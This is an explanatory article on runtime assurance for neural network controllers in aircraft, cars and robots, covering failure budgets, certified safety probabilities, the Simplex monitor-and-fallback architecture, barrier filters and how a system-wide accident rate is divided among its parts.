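# Runtime assurance and the failure budget of neural controllers

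## What is a failure budget, and why can a neural controller rarely meet it alone?

Runtime assurance is an architecture for control systems in which a simple, verified part monitors a complicated, unverified one and overrides it when safety requires. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, cars, spacecraft and walking robots, and in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) say it is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real-world autonomous systems. It is appealing partly because neural networks can learn to fly or drive well, but their makers can seldom prove that they do so as reliably as regulators demand. That demand takes the form of a failure budget, which sets the highest accident rate allowed for the whole system and the share of that rate that each part may contribute.

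### The control loop

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant, such as an aircraft, a car or a robot arm. Its state at any moment is a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. Sensors measure the state, a controller turns the measurement into a command, such as how far to move the elevator or how hard to brake, and the command changes the state. This cycle usually repeats many times a second. In symbols, x⁺ = F(x, u), where x is the present state, u the command and x⁺ the next state. The controller is the rule that picks u from x. In a neural controller, that rule is a trained neural network.

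Each command changes the state the controller must respond to next, so a slightly wrong command leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, in which the next command may be worse. Safety therefore depends on how the controller and the plant interact, and inspecting the network alone cannot establish it.

A conventional controller is often a short formula that an engineer can analyse by hand. A neural controller has no such formula, and Hobbs and colleagues write that the complexity of these networks often rules out rigorous guarantees. Statistical learning also keeps its overall error low by accepting worse performance on rare cases in return for better performance on common ones, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). This trade-off is sensible for most products but close to the worst possible for a failure budget, because a machine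 that handles ordinary conditions well will have most of its accidents in the rare cases. The academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards.

### What a certified probability covers

Researchers can nonetheless prove a lower bound on the probability that a plant under neural control stays safe over a stated time, assuming a stated plant model. This bound is called a certified probability.

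One way to obtain it uses a function V that assigns every state a positive number, which serves as a danger score. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions. Let ρ be the probability to be proved. V must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state. Under the neural controller, V must also fall on average at every step until the plant reaches its target, at least wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ). A score that falls on average can still climb by chance, but the probability that it ever climbs from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) is at most 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.99, the score would have to climb from 1 to 100 to reach an unsafe state, which happens in at most one run in a hundred.

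V is usually a neural network. A training program generates a candidate, and a verifier checks the conditions on a grid of cells covering the state space. The verifier uses a bound on how steeply V can change to cover the points in between. If a condition fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed and training resumes. Once every cell passes, the result is a mathematical proof, which flight testing cannot provide.

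The proof has three limits, and most of the trouble in the rest of the subject comes from them.

A failure budget covers a stated period. The guarantee from Badings and colleagues runs from the start until the plant reaches its target, so it applies per mission. If every flight lands within six minutes, the guarantee covers at most six minutes.

The guarantee holds for the worst starting state in a stated set, which makes it stronger than a guarantee for the average one. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds this worst case into its definition of the probability. The guarantee does not cover flights that begin outside the set.

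The guarantee also covers a stated plant model, which consists of the equations of motion and a probability distribution for gusts, sensor noise and other disturbances. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. A heavier payload or a worn actuator might be enough. *VeRecycle* (2025), a paper on reclaiming such guarantees after a system has changed, defines each certificate for one system and one control policy, so the old proof no longer applies as it stands if either changes.

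### The hourly target

Regulators express acceptable failure rates per hour. The best-known figure for large airplanes appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, the United States regulator. Under the circular, a catastrophic failure condition (one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane) should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less.

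The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from a failure budget. In the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the airplane's systems caused about a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed below 10⁻⁷ proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the value but does not present it as an accident-rate goal, and an applicant who meets it has still not complied if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

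For road vehicles, a footnote to the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show an absence of unreasonable risk. The figure comes from the 2022 text, which the European Commission amended in 2026. Unlike the aviation figure, which applies to a single failure condition, the road figure covers deaths from every cause within the automated system's operation.

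Now take a neural controller with a certified probability of 0.99 for a six-minute flight, a tenth of an hour. If the hazard rate h is constant, the conversion takes one line:

exp(−0.1 h) = 0.99, so h = −ln(0.99) / 0.1 ≈ 0.1 failures per hour.

That is one failure in ten hours, a hundred million times the aviation target of one in a billion hours. The rate is a million times the road figure if each failure counts as one death, which is surely too harsh.

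Assuming a constant hazard rate hardly affects the result. A certificate fixes only the total risk for the flight, and nearly all of it may fall in the last thirty seconds before landing. But the FAA normally computes its hourly average by dividing the probability of failure on a typical flight by the length of that flight, and 0.01 divided by 0.1 hours again gives 0.1 per hour.

A more serious reservation is that the certificate is only a bound. A controller with a certificate of 0.99 may actually fail once in a million flights, and the proof technique may be too coarse to show it. An applicant still gets credit only for what the evidence supports.

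### Two ways to close the gap

One way to meet the budget is to prove a higher probability of safety. For various hourly failure rates, the table gives the certified probability that a six-minute flight would need and how high the danger score V must then be in the unsafe states.

| Certified probability for six minutes | Failures per hour still possible | Height V must reach | Natural logarithm of that height |
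|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10⁻¹ | 10² | 4.6 |
| 0.999999 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁶ | 13.8 |
| 0.99999999 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁸ | 18.4 |
| 0.9999999999 | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 23.0 |

The third column shows why high probabilities used to be out of reach. V has to rise from 1 to its full height somewhere between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so a higher probability requires a steeper V, which needs a finer grid and more computing. Badings and colleagues avoided much of this by working with the logarithm of the conditions, which replaces the third column with the fourth. They report consistently verifying probabilities as high as 99.9999%. This is a large advance, but for six-minute flights it still allows 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, ten thousand times the aviation figure.

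The number of state variables in the plant sets another limit, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with it. Kong and colleagues, who train the certificate so that its conditions hold by construction, reach practical limits at around five variables. Hobbs and colleagues need eight just to describe the positions and velocities of two aircraft in level formation. For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a method based on random samples, which they have used with at least ten variables. This method guarantees only, with high confidence, that the conditions hold outside a small region of states. The proof of safety requires them to hold inside that region too, which the method does not guarantee.

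Faster computers and better mathematics may push both limits back, but they would do little to make the plant model more accurate. Suppose there is one chance in ten thousand that the model leaves out something that matters, such as the effect of ice on the wings. That chance is a million times larger than a proven failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and further proof about the same model does nothing to reduce it. At the aviation target, the weak point is how well the model matches the aircraft, and the evidence for that has to come from measurement.

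For large airplanes, a certificate would not be enough, because the FAA also asks designers to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, regardless of its probability, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. The agency allows narrow exceptions, for instance when a failure is so physically implausible that it agrees the failure will never occur. A neural controller whose failure alone could cause a crash would be very unlikely to qualify, even if its certificate showed an extremely low probability of failure.

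The other way to close the gap is to accept that the neural controller will sometimes fail and to add parts that catch the failures, an approach called runtime assurance. A monitor determines whether the neural controller may keep control, and when it may not, a simpler, verified fallback controller takes over. An accident then requires more than one thing to go wrong, unless a single cause makes all the parts fail at once, and the designer can divide the failure budget among the parts instead of assigning all of it to the network. The literature has many names for these parts. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, call the two controllers primary and backup.

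The quality of the neural controller still matters under runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues hold that an assured mechanism guarantees safety whichever primary controller is used, but they also caution that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, not to replace having some level of confidence in the primary controller. The two statements are compatible because the guarantee assumes that the mechanism works as verified and the plant behaves as modelled. In practice, monitors miss things and fallback controllers fail, and the more often the neural controller needs them, the more often those failures matter.

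### Design faults and independence

Before engineers can put numbers on the parts, they need to know what kind of failure the numbers describe. A random hardware failure, such as a worn-out bearing or a dead memory chip, strikes one unit at an unpredictable time, but engineers can measure the rate of such failures across a fleet. A design fault is present in every unit from the first day and causes trouble whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. Duplicate hardware protects against random failures but not against design faults. If a neural controller steers wrongly in low sun, a second computer running the same network will steer wrongly at the same moment.

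The FAA distinguishes errors from failures. An "error" is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. The FAA applies its probability figures to hazards that are statistically controllable. It handles errors in complex systems through development assurance, a planned process of finding and correcting mistakes that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe.

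A certified probability fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is a probability, but its randomness comes from modelled gusts and noise, while the network's mistakes in response to them are design faults. An applicant cannot enter 0.99 into a safety analysis as if it were the measured reliability of a pump. The applicant must also argue that the modelled disturbances resemble those in service.

Independence also has two meanings: statistical independence and separate development. Two failures are statistically independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). In that case, knowing that the neural controller has failed doesn't change the probability that the monitor fails. Separate development means that different people built or checked the parts, from different requirements and data. The National Academies recommend that the team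 verifying a learned component should be separate from the teams that specified and built it, and should collect its own data.

A company that develops the neural controller and its monitor separately must still show that their failures are statistically independent, because two teams that never meet may both overlook the same kind of fog. If the controller and the monitor each fail on one flight in a thousand, both would fail on one flight in a million if their failures were independent, but a shared weakness in fog could keep that rate close to one in a thousand. The FAA defines any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure.

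A developer who uses a neural controller certified at 0.99 for a task that requires ten nines is relying on the monitor and the fallback controller to make up the difference. What evidence is needed to show that they can?

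## How do a monitor and a fallback controller keep an unverified controller safe?

If the monitor and the fallback controller are ideal, a short proof shows that the plant stays safe whatever the neural controller commands. The proof is for a design called the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to upgrade control software safely while a plant is running. Shutting down a large industrial plant to install new software is expensive, and faulty new software can cost more than the shutdown. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrates the design on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

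Lui Sha, a co-author of that paper, summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, while a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any. That component then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program overruns its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

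A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor can instead accept a command as long as it would leave the plant in a state that the simple controller can handle. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complicated. The secondary controller uses control laws that pilots had flown with on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years, and the normal controller should keep the airplane within the conditions in which the secondary one can fly it stably. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treats Simplex more generally, as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

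### The recoverable region

The proof needs an exact definition of the states that the fallback controller can handle. Some states are unsafe, such as those in which a car touches a wall. All other states are allowed, but an allowed state may still lead unavoidably to an unsafe one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which no controller can stop in time.

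A safe set is a set of allowed states that the plant, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. The recoverable region is the largest safe set of the fallback controller. In symbols, let β(x) be the command that the fallback controller gives in state x. The recoverable region R is then the largest set with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If x is in R, then the next state under the fallback controller, F(x, β(x)), is also in R.

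This definition comes from *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates it with a rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and with deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. R therefore consists of the states in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than this distance.

R depends on the fallback controller as well as the plant. A fallback controller that could also steer around the obstacle would have a larger R than one that only brakes. R can be no larger than the viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of commands keeps the plant safe.

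### The switching rule and its proof

Three things happen at every step:

1. The neural controller computes a command u for the present state x.
2. The monitor predicts the next state, F(x, u).
3. If the predicted state is in R, the plant receives u. Otherwise it receives β(x).

If the plant starts in R, we can prove by induction that it stays there. Suppose the plant is in R at step k. If the monitor passes the network's command, the next state is in R because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor rejects the command, the plant receives β(x), and the next state is in R because the fallback controller never takes the plant out of R. In both cases the plant is in R at step k + 1. Since R contains no unsafe state, the plant is safe at every step.

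This safety argument doesn't depend on the network. Replacing the network with a random number generator would leave the plant just as safe, though it would perform its task poorly. Safety is guaranteed if the argument's assumptions hold, whereas a certified probability still allows some chance of failure.

The same logic applies when there are gusts or other disturbances, but the monitor has to check every next state that a disturbance within stated limits could produce, and R's second property has to hold for all of them. Designers often simplify a monitor by letting it reject more commands than necessary. Phan and colleagues describe one method that shrinks R by the farthest the state could move in a single step and rejects every command once the plant is outside the smaller region. The proof still holds, but some switches to the fallback controller are unnecessary.

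### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on six assumptions.

1. The plant model F is correct, or its error has a known limit. The monitor's prediction and the region R both come from the model. If damage changes how the plant moves, the old region may no longer be valid, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out.
2. The monitor and the fallback controller know the state. Phan and colleagues assume full access to it and note that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past measurements is error-prone.
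3. The delay before the fallback controller takes effect has a known upper limit, and the switching rule allows for it.
4. The actuators work. A perfect braking command does nothing if the brakes have failed, and Wang and colleagues exclude actuator and sensor failures explicitly.
5. The plant starts inside R. Without this the induction has no first step.
6. The monitor and the fallback controller behave as their verification says, and the unverified controller cannot corrupt them, for example through a shared computer. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, observe that many papers on Simplex take a verified fallback controller and a correct switching rule as given. They add that skipping the verification forfeits every safety guarantee.

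Wang and colleagues try to weaken the assumption about the model. Their design adds a component that continuously estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, or the state is about to leave the recoverable region, control passes to a fallback controller built to tolerate such departures. But their proof requires known limits on the size of the departures and a minimum time between physical failures, so the designers still have to justify a model, although a looser one.

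The proof also treats the monitor as infallible. A monitor that sometimes misses a dangerous command needs a probabilistic guarantee instead.

### A car that has to stop

Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with a fallback controller that brakes at 5 m/s². If the brakes acted at once, the car would need 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop.

Now suppose that up to 0.3 seconds can pass between the last check the car passed and the moment the brakes take effect. The network still controls the car during that time, so the monitor's threshold has to cover the worst the network could do, which in this example is to accelerate at 3 m/s². The car then covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² ≈ 6.1 m and reaches 20.9 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.9² / 10 ≈ 43.7 m, so the car needs about 50 m in all. With a threshold of 40 m, the car could hit the obstacle at almost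 10 m/s.

Errors in the model or the measured state add to the distance.

| Situation at a measured 20 m/s | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Brakes act at once | 40.0 m |
| 0.3 s delay, network holds its speed | 46.0 m |
| 0.3 s delay, network accelerates at 3 m/s² | 49.8 m |
| The same, and the true speed is 21 m/s | 54.4 m |
| The same as the 49.8 m case, but the brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 60.7 m |
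| Delay, acceleration, wrong speed and weak brakes together | 66.4 m |

Weak braking matters most here. If the designers set the threshold at 50 m and a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the car can still hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the proof was correct for a dry road. Raising the threshold to 66 m can protect against this, but the fallback controller will then take over in many situations where the network would have stopped comfortably by itself.

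No threshold helps if a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead. The car is then outside R even though the network issued no bad command, and the proof no longer applies. To cover such cases, the plant model has to include pedestrians who might step out, so the car must slow down wherever one could be hidden.

### Retraining the network

In traditional Simplex, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. The mission usually fails as a result, and the network remains as likely to make the same mistake on the next one. Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to correct the network while the fallback controller is in control, and then return control to the network.

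While the fallback controller drives, the network keeps computing commands, but they don't reach the plant. A simulation applies each command for one step, and a training program adds the result to a pool of examples, with a large penalty if the command would have taken the plant out of R. The program retrains the network on this pool at every step until the network regains control. Control returns to the network when a simulation of the network and the plant predicts no new handover for a chosen number of steps. A simpler version returns control once the state is far enough from the switching boundary.

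The penalty matters. In an experiment with a simulated inverted pendulum (a pole that a controller has to keep balanced), Phan and colleagues trained networks for a million steps and tested them from 1,000 random starting states. For some networks, whenever a command would have taken the pendulum out of R, the program substituted the fallback controller's command and trained on that. These networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests. The networks that trained on their own bad commands, with a penalty attached, produced none. A likely reason is that the substituted training data contained no examples of bad commands and their penalties. A perfect monitor would have kept both groups equally safe, but it would have had to intervene in every run of the networks trained on substituted commands.

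With Neural Simplex, engineers still have to verify the fallback controller, the monitor and the region R before the plant starts. The condition for returning control to the neural controller affects only performance, because the monitor keeps checking every command afterwards.

### Checking the fallback controller during operation

Verifying a fallback controller in advance is difficult for many plants. If the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a verified one by a standard method. For nonlinear plants there is no direct method, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their design does without a verified fallback controller. It works like this:

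1. The monitor always holds a stored sequence of commands that it has already checked. The sequence ends in a condition that the plant can hold indefinitely, such as standing still at the side of the road.
2. The neural controller computes a command, and the fallback controller proposes a new sequence that begins with that command and then brings the plant to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the new sequence on the plant model. If there are disturbances, it computes all the states that they could lead to. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the stored one.
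4. The plant executes the first command of whichever sequence is now in store.

If the check fails or takes too long, the plant continues with the old sequence. The proof is again by induction, this time over the stored sequence. The sequence is safe at the start, and the monitor only replaces it with another safe one. The plant stays safe even if the fallback controller is wrong or is itself a neural network.

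Safety now depends more on the monitor, which needs an accurate plant model, an initial safe sequence, and a fast enough computer. If the computer is too slow, checks go unfinished and the system repeatedly switches to the stored sequence. Mehmood and colleagues note that a monitor could trivially ensure safety by rejecting every command, so they prove a second theorem about when the main controller keeps full control. It does so if all its commands are recoverable and the fallback controller and the monitor both find a safe sequence whenever one exists. In one of their simulations, fifteen F-16 aircraft cross a circle under neural controllers that occasionally give unsafe commands. Two of the aircraft collide when the networks fly alone, but all fifteen stay at least 1,500 feet apart under Black-Box Simplex.

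*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) had earlier proposed a design between the two. The backup controller has a region in which it is known to be safe, but the main controller may leave that region if it first supplies a path back that passes a check. When engineers do less work on the backup controller in advance, the main controller has to demonstrate more in real time.

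### Barrier filters and shields

A Simplex system gives the plant either the network's command or the fallback controller's, and the change can be abrupt. A barrier-function filter adjusts the network's command by as little as safety requires. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The closer the plant is to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, so it never drops below zero. Among the permitted commands, an optimisation program selects the one closest to the network's.

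For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, d − v²/10. With γ = 1 per second and no delay, the condition becomes u ≤ 5(h/v − 1), where u is the acceleration. At 20 m/s and 72 m from the obstacle, the network may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 60 m it can no longer accelerate. At 50 m the filter makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m at the full 5 m/s². A Simplex monitor would have let the network control the car until the last moment and then braked as hard as possible.

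A filter needs no separate fallback controller, but its designers have to find h and prove that a permitted command always exists within the limits of the brakes and the engine. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) call this an open problem for nonlinear plants with limited commands. They add that the optimisation may fail or finish late, and that small fluctuations near the edge can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

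Researchers use the word "shield" more loosely. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a common name for runtime assurance during the training of a network. Maderbacher and colleagues apply it to any component that directly alters a controller's output. They also mention that if a plant has finitely many states, a program can compute the shield automatically by using methods from game theory, which treat control as a game between the plant and its environment. The program removes the unsafe states, then repeatedly removes every state from which the environment could force the plant into a removed one, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states are a finite version of the viability kernel, and the shield blocks any command that could lead out of them. This method doesn't require a hand-designed fallback controller, but for a real car or aircraft somebody has to show that the finite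 model covers everything the machine can do.

### Enlarging the region during operation

A proven recoverable region is usually smaller than the true one, because verification tools overestimate where the plant might go. As a result, the monitor sometimes intervenes when there is no danger. Recent work tries to enlarge the region while the plant is running.

Maderbacher and colleagues start from a region that they have proved safe at design time. When the network gives a command that would leave this region, the fallback controller takes over, and a program then tries to prove that the fallback controller would have been safe from the state the command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, that state and all those reachable from it join the region, and the monitor will not intervene there again. If it fails, the program looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into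 the known region. Part of the proof is therefore done during operation, but only after the fallback controller has taken over, so safety does not depend on how quickly the program finishes. The region grows mainly around the states that this particular network visits.

Jäger and colleagues do all the proofs at design time and combine them during operation. They use a small wheeled robot that must stay within 1 m of a path, and its fallback controller recovers more easily on some bends than on others. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a recoverable region for each. As the robot moves, the monitor estimates which ranges lie ahead and uses the states that their regions share. This shared region is at least as large as one valid for every possible bend, and usually larger. The method requires the robot to estimate the path's curvature correctly.

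They tested the design by repeatedly reversing the steering of the unverified controller. In the first stage, they simulated the robot in four sets of 1,000 runs, using the equations from their proofs. They then used a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation in the first stage and the largest on circular paths in the other two. The look-ahead is how far into the future the monitor predicts the state before it checks the region.

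| Setting | Look-ahead | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Same equations as the proofs | 0.05 s | 0.98 m |
| Simulator with slip and noise | 0.05 s | 3.28 m |
| Simulator with slip and noise | 0.5 s | 0.81 m |
| Real robot | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| Real robot | 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| Real robot | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The proof held as long as the model was exact. On the real robot, the same short look-ahead allowed a deviation of more than 11 m, although the proven limit was 1 m. A longer look-ahead solved the problem, as the extra 10 m did for the car. The robot still broke the limit in 3 of 129 interventions with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, but in none of 70 with 0.75 seconds. Jäger and colleagues found these values by trial, so the real robot's safety depends on the tests as well as the proof. They suggest adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the equations so that the proofs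 could set the margin.

A neural network trained to imitate a human operator also drove the robot. In three runs on an urban track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the fallback controllers intervened about once per run, excluding the start and finish, for roughly a second each time. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 m. These runs show that the design can work with a real network, but three are too few to show much about how often it would fail. The monitor's computation took at most 4.1 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle, which suggests that the delay is small, although longer times have not been ruled out.

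### Giving control back

Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the fallback controller keeps control until a stated release condition holds, and unlatched if control returns as soon as the plant is back in the safe set. An unlatched system tends to switch back and forth near the boundary. Jäger and colleagues avoid this by returning control only when the robot is well inside the region.

The induction proof holds whichever rule the designers choose for returning control to the network, but the network's certified probability of staying safe depends on the plant's state at that moment, because each return in effect starts a new mission. If the state lies in the certificate's starting set, a guarantee of 0.99 applies afresh. Elsewhere the certificate limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state only to V(x)/100, where V is the danger score, so a return at a state where V is 20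 has a guarantee of only 0.8. States near the edge of R, where handovers occur, are the most likely to have high scores. A designer who wants to rely on the certificate should therefore wait until the plant is back in the starting set, which may be much smaller than R. Retraining the network in the meantime voids the certificate.

Each return also brings a new chance of failure. With ten returns in one flight, the network has eleven attempts, and the certificate guarantees only that the probability of at least one failure is no more than 0.11. Repeated handovers suggest that the certificate's model is wrong. Suppose the network endangers the plant three times in a row, each time after a return to the starting set. If the model were right, the probability of this would be at most one in a million, so an error in the model is a far more likely explanation than bad luck. If the recoverable region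 was computed from the same model, the fallback controller may fail to keep the plant safe too.

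## How is the failure budget divided, and how reliable must the neural controller then be?

In practice, a monitor sometimes acts too late and a fallback controller sometimes fails, so engineers must calculate the risk of an accident instead of proving that the system is safe. They use an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each part of the system that could still prevent an accident. They then work backwards through the same tree to find how reliable the neural controller must be.

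### The event tree

The main branch starts with a demand, an occasion on which the plant would become unsafe unless something overrode the neural controller. Let λ be the number of demands per hour. A demand can end in three ways:

- The monitor fails to act in time, and there is an accident. The probability of this is m, the miss probability. An override that comes too late for the fallback controller to save the plant also counts as a miss.
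- The monitor acts in time, but the fallback controller fails. The probability that it fails, once it has control, is b.
- Both parts work, and the plant stays safe.

Accidents can also start without a demand. The monitor sometimes hands over control when the network would have managed. These needless switches happen φ times per hour, and each gives the fallback controller another chance to fail. Some failures, such as a loss of shared power or a jammed actuator, defeat every part at once. Their hourly rate is the bypass rate κ.

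Adding up the branches that end in an accident gives the accident rate H:

H = λm + λ(1 − m)b + φb + κ ≤ λm + (λ + φ)b + κ.

The expression on the right is slightly too high because it leaves out the factor (1 − m), but m is so small that this hardly matters.

The formula doesn't require failures to be independent, because m and b are conditional probabilities. The miss probability m is conditional on there being a demand, and b is conditional on the fallback controller having received control. For any two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

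The condition makes a large difference in practice. Suppose that a monitor misses one dangerous state in ten in fog and one in a million in clear air. If fog covers 1% of driving time, the average miss rate over driving time is about 0.001. But if the network also performs worse in fog, and half of all demands occur there, m is about 0.05, fifty times higher. The formula is correct only with 0.05. An engineer who has measured the monitor and the network separately therefore needs a further argument before using the monitor's measured miss rate as m.

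Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* gives a similar sum for software with a monitor. The first term is the failure rate of the main software multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The second, much like κ, covers mechanisms that the two share, and the third covers false alarms, which can cause harm themselves. In a control system, much of that harm comes from the fallback controller failing after a false alarm, so φ is multiplied by b.

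All of this assumes that failures have a rate. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes an earlier bound by Kaczmarek, which calculates risk from a monitor's measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and detection delay. Al-Eryani objects that an attacker has no such rate. In the mobile networks he studies, handsets supply many of the monitor's measurements. An attacker who controls enough handsets can make safe and unsafe sequences of events produce identical measurements, and no monitor that relies on those measurements can tell them apart. The attacker then effectively chooses m. A failure budget can cover faults and bad luck, but protection against sabotage needs a separate argument.

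### A worked budget

In this example, the target is 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, the same number as the European Union's indicative figure for road deaths. The designers allow 4 × 10⁻⁸ for missed demands, 4 × 10⁻⁸ for failures of the fallback controller and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for bypasses. One needless switch occurs every hundred hours, so φ = 0.01 per hour. As before, each mission lasts six minutes.

With a certificate of 0.99 per mission, the neural controller may cause about 0.1 demands per hour. The other two parts must then satisfy

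m ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.1 = 4 × 10⁻⁷,

b ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The budget allows the monitor to miss one demand in 2.5 million and the fallback controller to fail about once in 2.8 million handovers. The network is now much easier to certify, but only because the monitor and fallback controller must be this reliable.

Now suppose that the certificate is 0.9999. Demands fall to about 0.001 per hour, and the requirements become

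m ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.001 = 4 × 10⁻⁵,

b ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

If the true demand rate is lower than the certificate's bound, H is lower too. The conversion holds only if every return of control happens inside the certificate's starting set. Demands from causes that the plant model leaves out are additional to λ.

Dividing the budget differently would not help much. Giving the whole 10⁻⁷ to missed demands would raise the limit on m by a factor of only 2.5, while reducing the demand rate a hundredfold would raise it by a factor of 100.

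The fallback controller's probability of failure, b, also depends on how long it has to work. In traditional Simplex, b must cover the rest of the mission. If the fallback's hardware breaks down once in a million hours, six minutes of operation adds 10⁻⁷ to b, more than a quarter of what the controller certified at 0.99 allows. Returning control to the network after ten seconds would reduce this to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the network could then cause another demand after each return.

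### Why needless switches matter

The second network is a hundred times better than the first, but it eases the requirement on the fallback controller only tenfold, because the fallback controller has to work after every handover, whether or not there was a demand. There are 0.11 handovers per hour with the first network, nearly all caused by demands, and 0.011 with the second, of which ten in eleven are needless.

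Improving the network further would barely loosen the requirement on the fallback controller. Even with a perfect network, which would cause no demands, the monitor would still hand over control once every hundred hours. The limit on b would then be 4 × 10⁻⁶, only 10% above the limit for the network certified at 0.9999. Reducing needless switches (φ) tenfold would help far more, raising that network's limit to 2 × 10⁻⁵. For the network certified at 0.99, the same reduction would raise the limit by only about 9%.

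This comparison holds φ constant, which probably biases it slightly against the better network. A network that steers smoothly should come near the monitor's threshold less often, so φ may fall along with λ. The designers would have to measure how far it falls.

They could also reduce φ by making the monitor less sensitive, but this tends to increase m. Al-Eryani points out that tuning a monitor for a given false-alarm rate enlarges the region in which the network keeps control, and that this uses up the same safety margin as delay. The choice between thresholds of 50 m and 66 m for the braking car involved this trade-off.

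Recent methods for guaranteeing a monitor's error rate usually control one of the two errors. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates a monitor on recorded runs so that its false-negative rate, which corresponds roughly to m, stays below a chosen limit. (MPC, or model predictive control, picks commands by predicting their effects a short time ahead.) The basic guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the proof then limits the error that a change in conditions can introduce. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) instead guarantees a limit on the probability of a false alarm. Its monitor checks during operation whether a danger score like V falls on average. How well it detects real violations was measured in experiments, not proven. If such an alarm triggered the handover, it would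 help to limit φ but would not provide a proven value for m.

A needless switch can also be disruptive. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were recovering from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated the airplane's real but extreme roll rates as faulty data and triggered a reset. Rushby lists the incident as a monitor failure in which the monitor responded without a demand.

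For a car, the typical needless switch is a hard stop with a clear road ahead and another car close behind. Suppose one such stop in 10,000 leads to a rear-end collision. At 0.01 stops per hour, these collisions would happen 10⁻⁶ times per hour, ten times the entire budget. To stay within the fallback controller's share, the monitor could trigger at most one needless stop in 2,500 hours, even if the fallback controller never failed in any other way.

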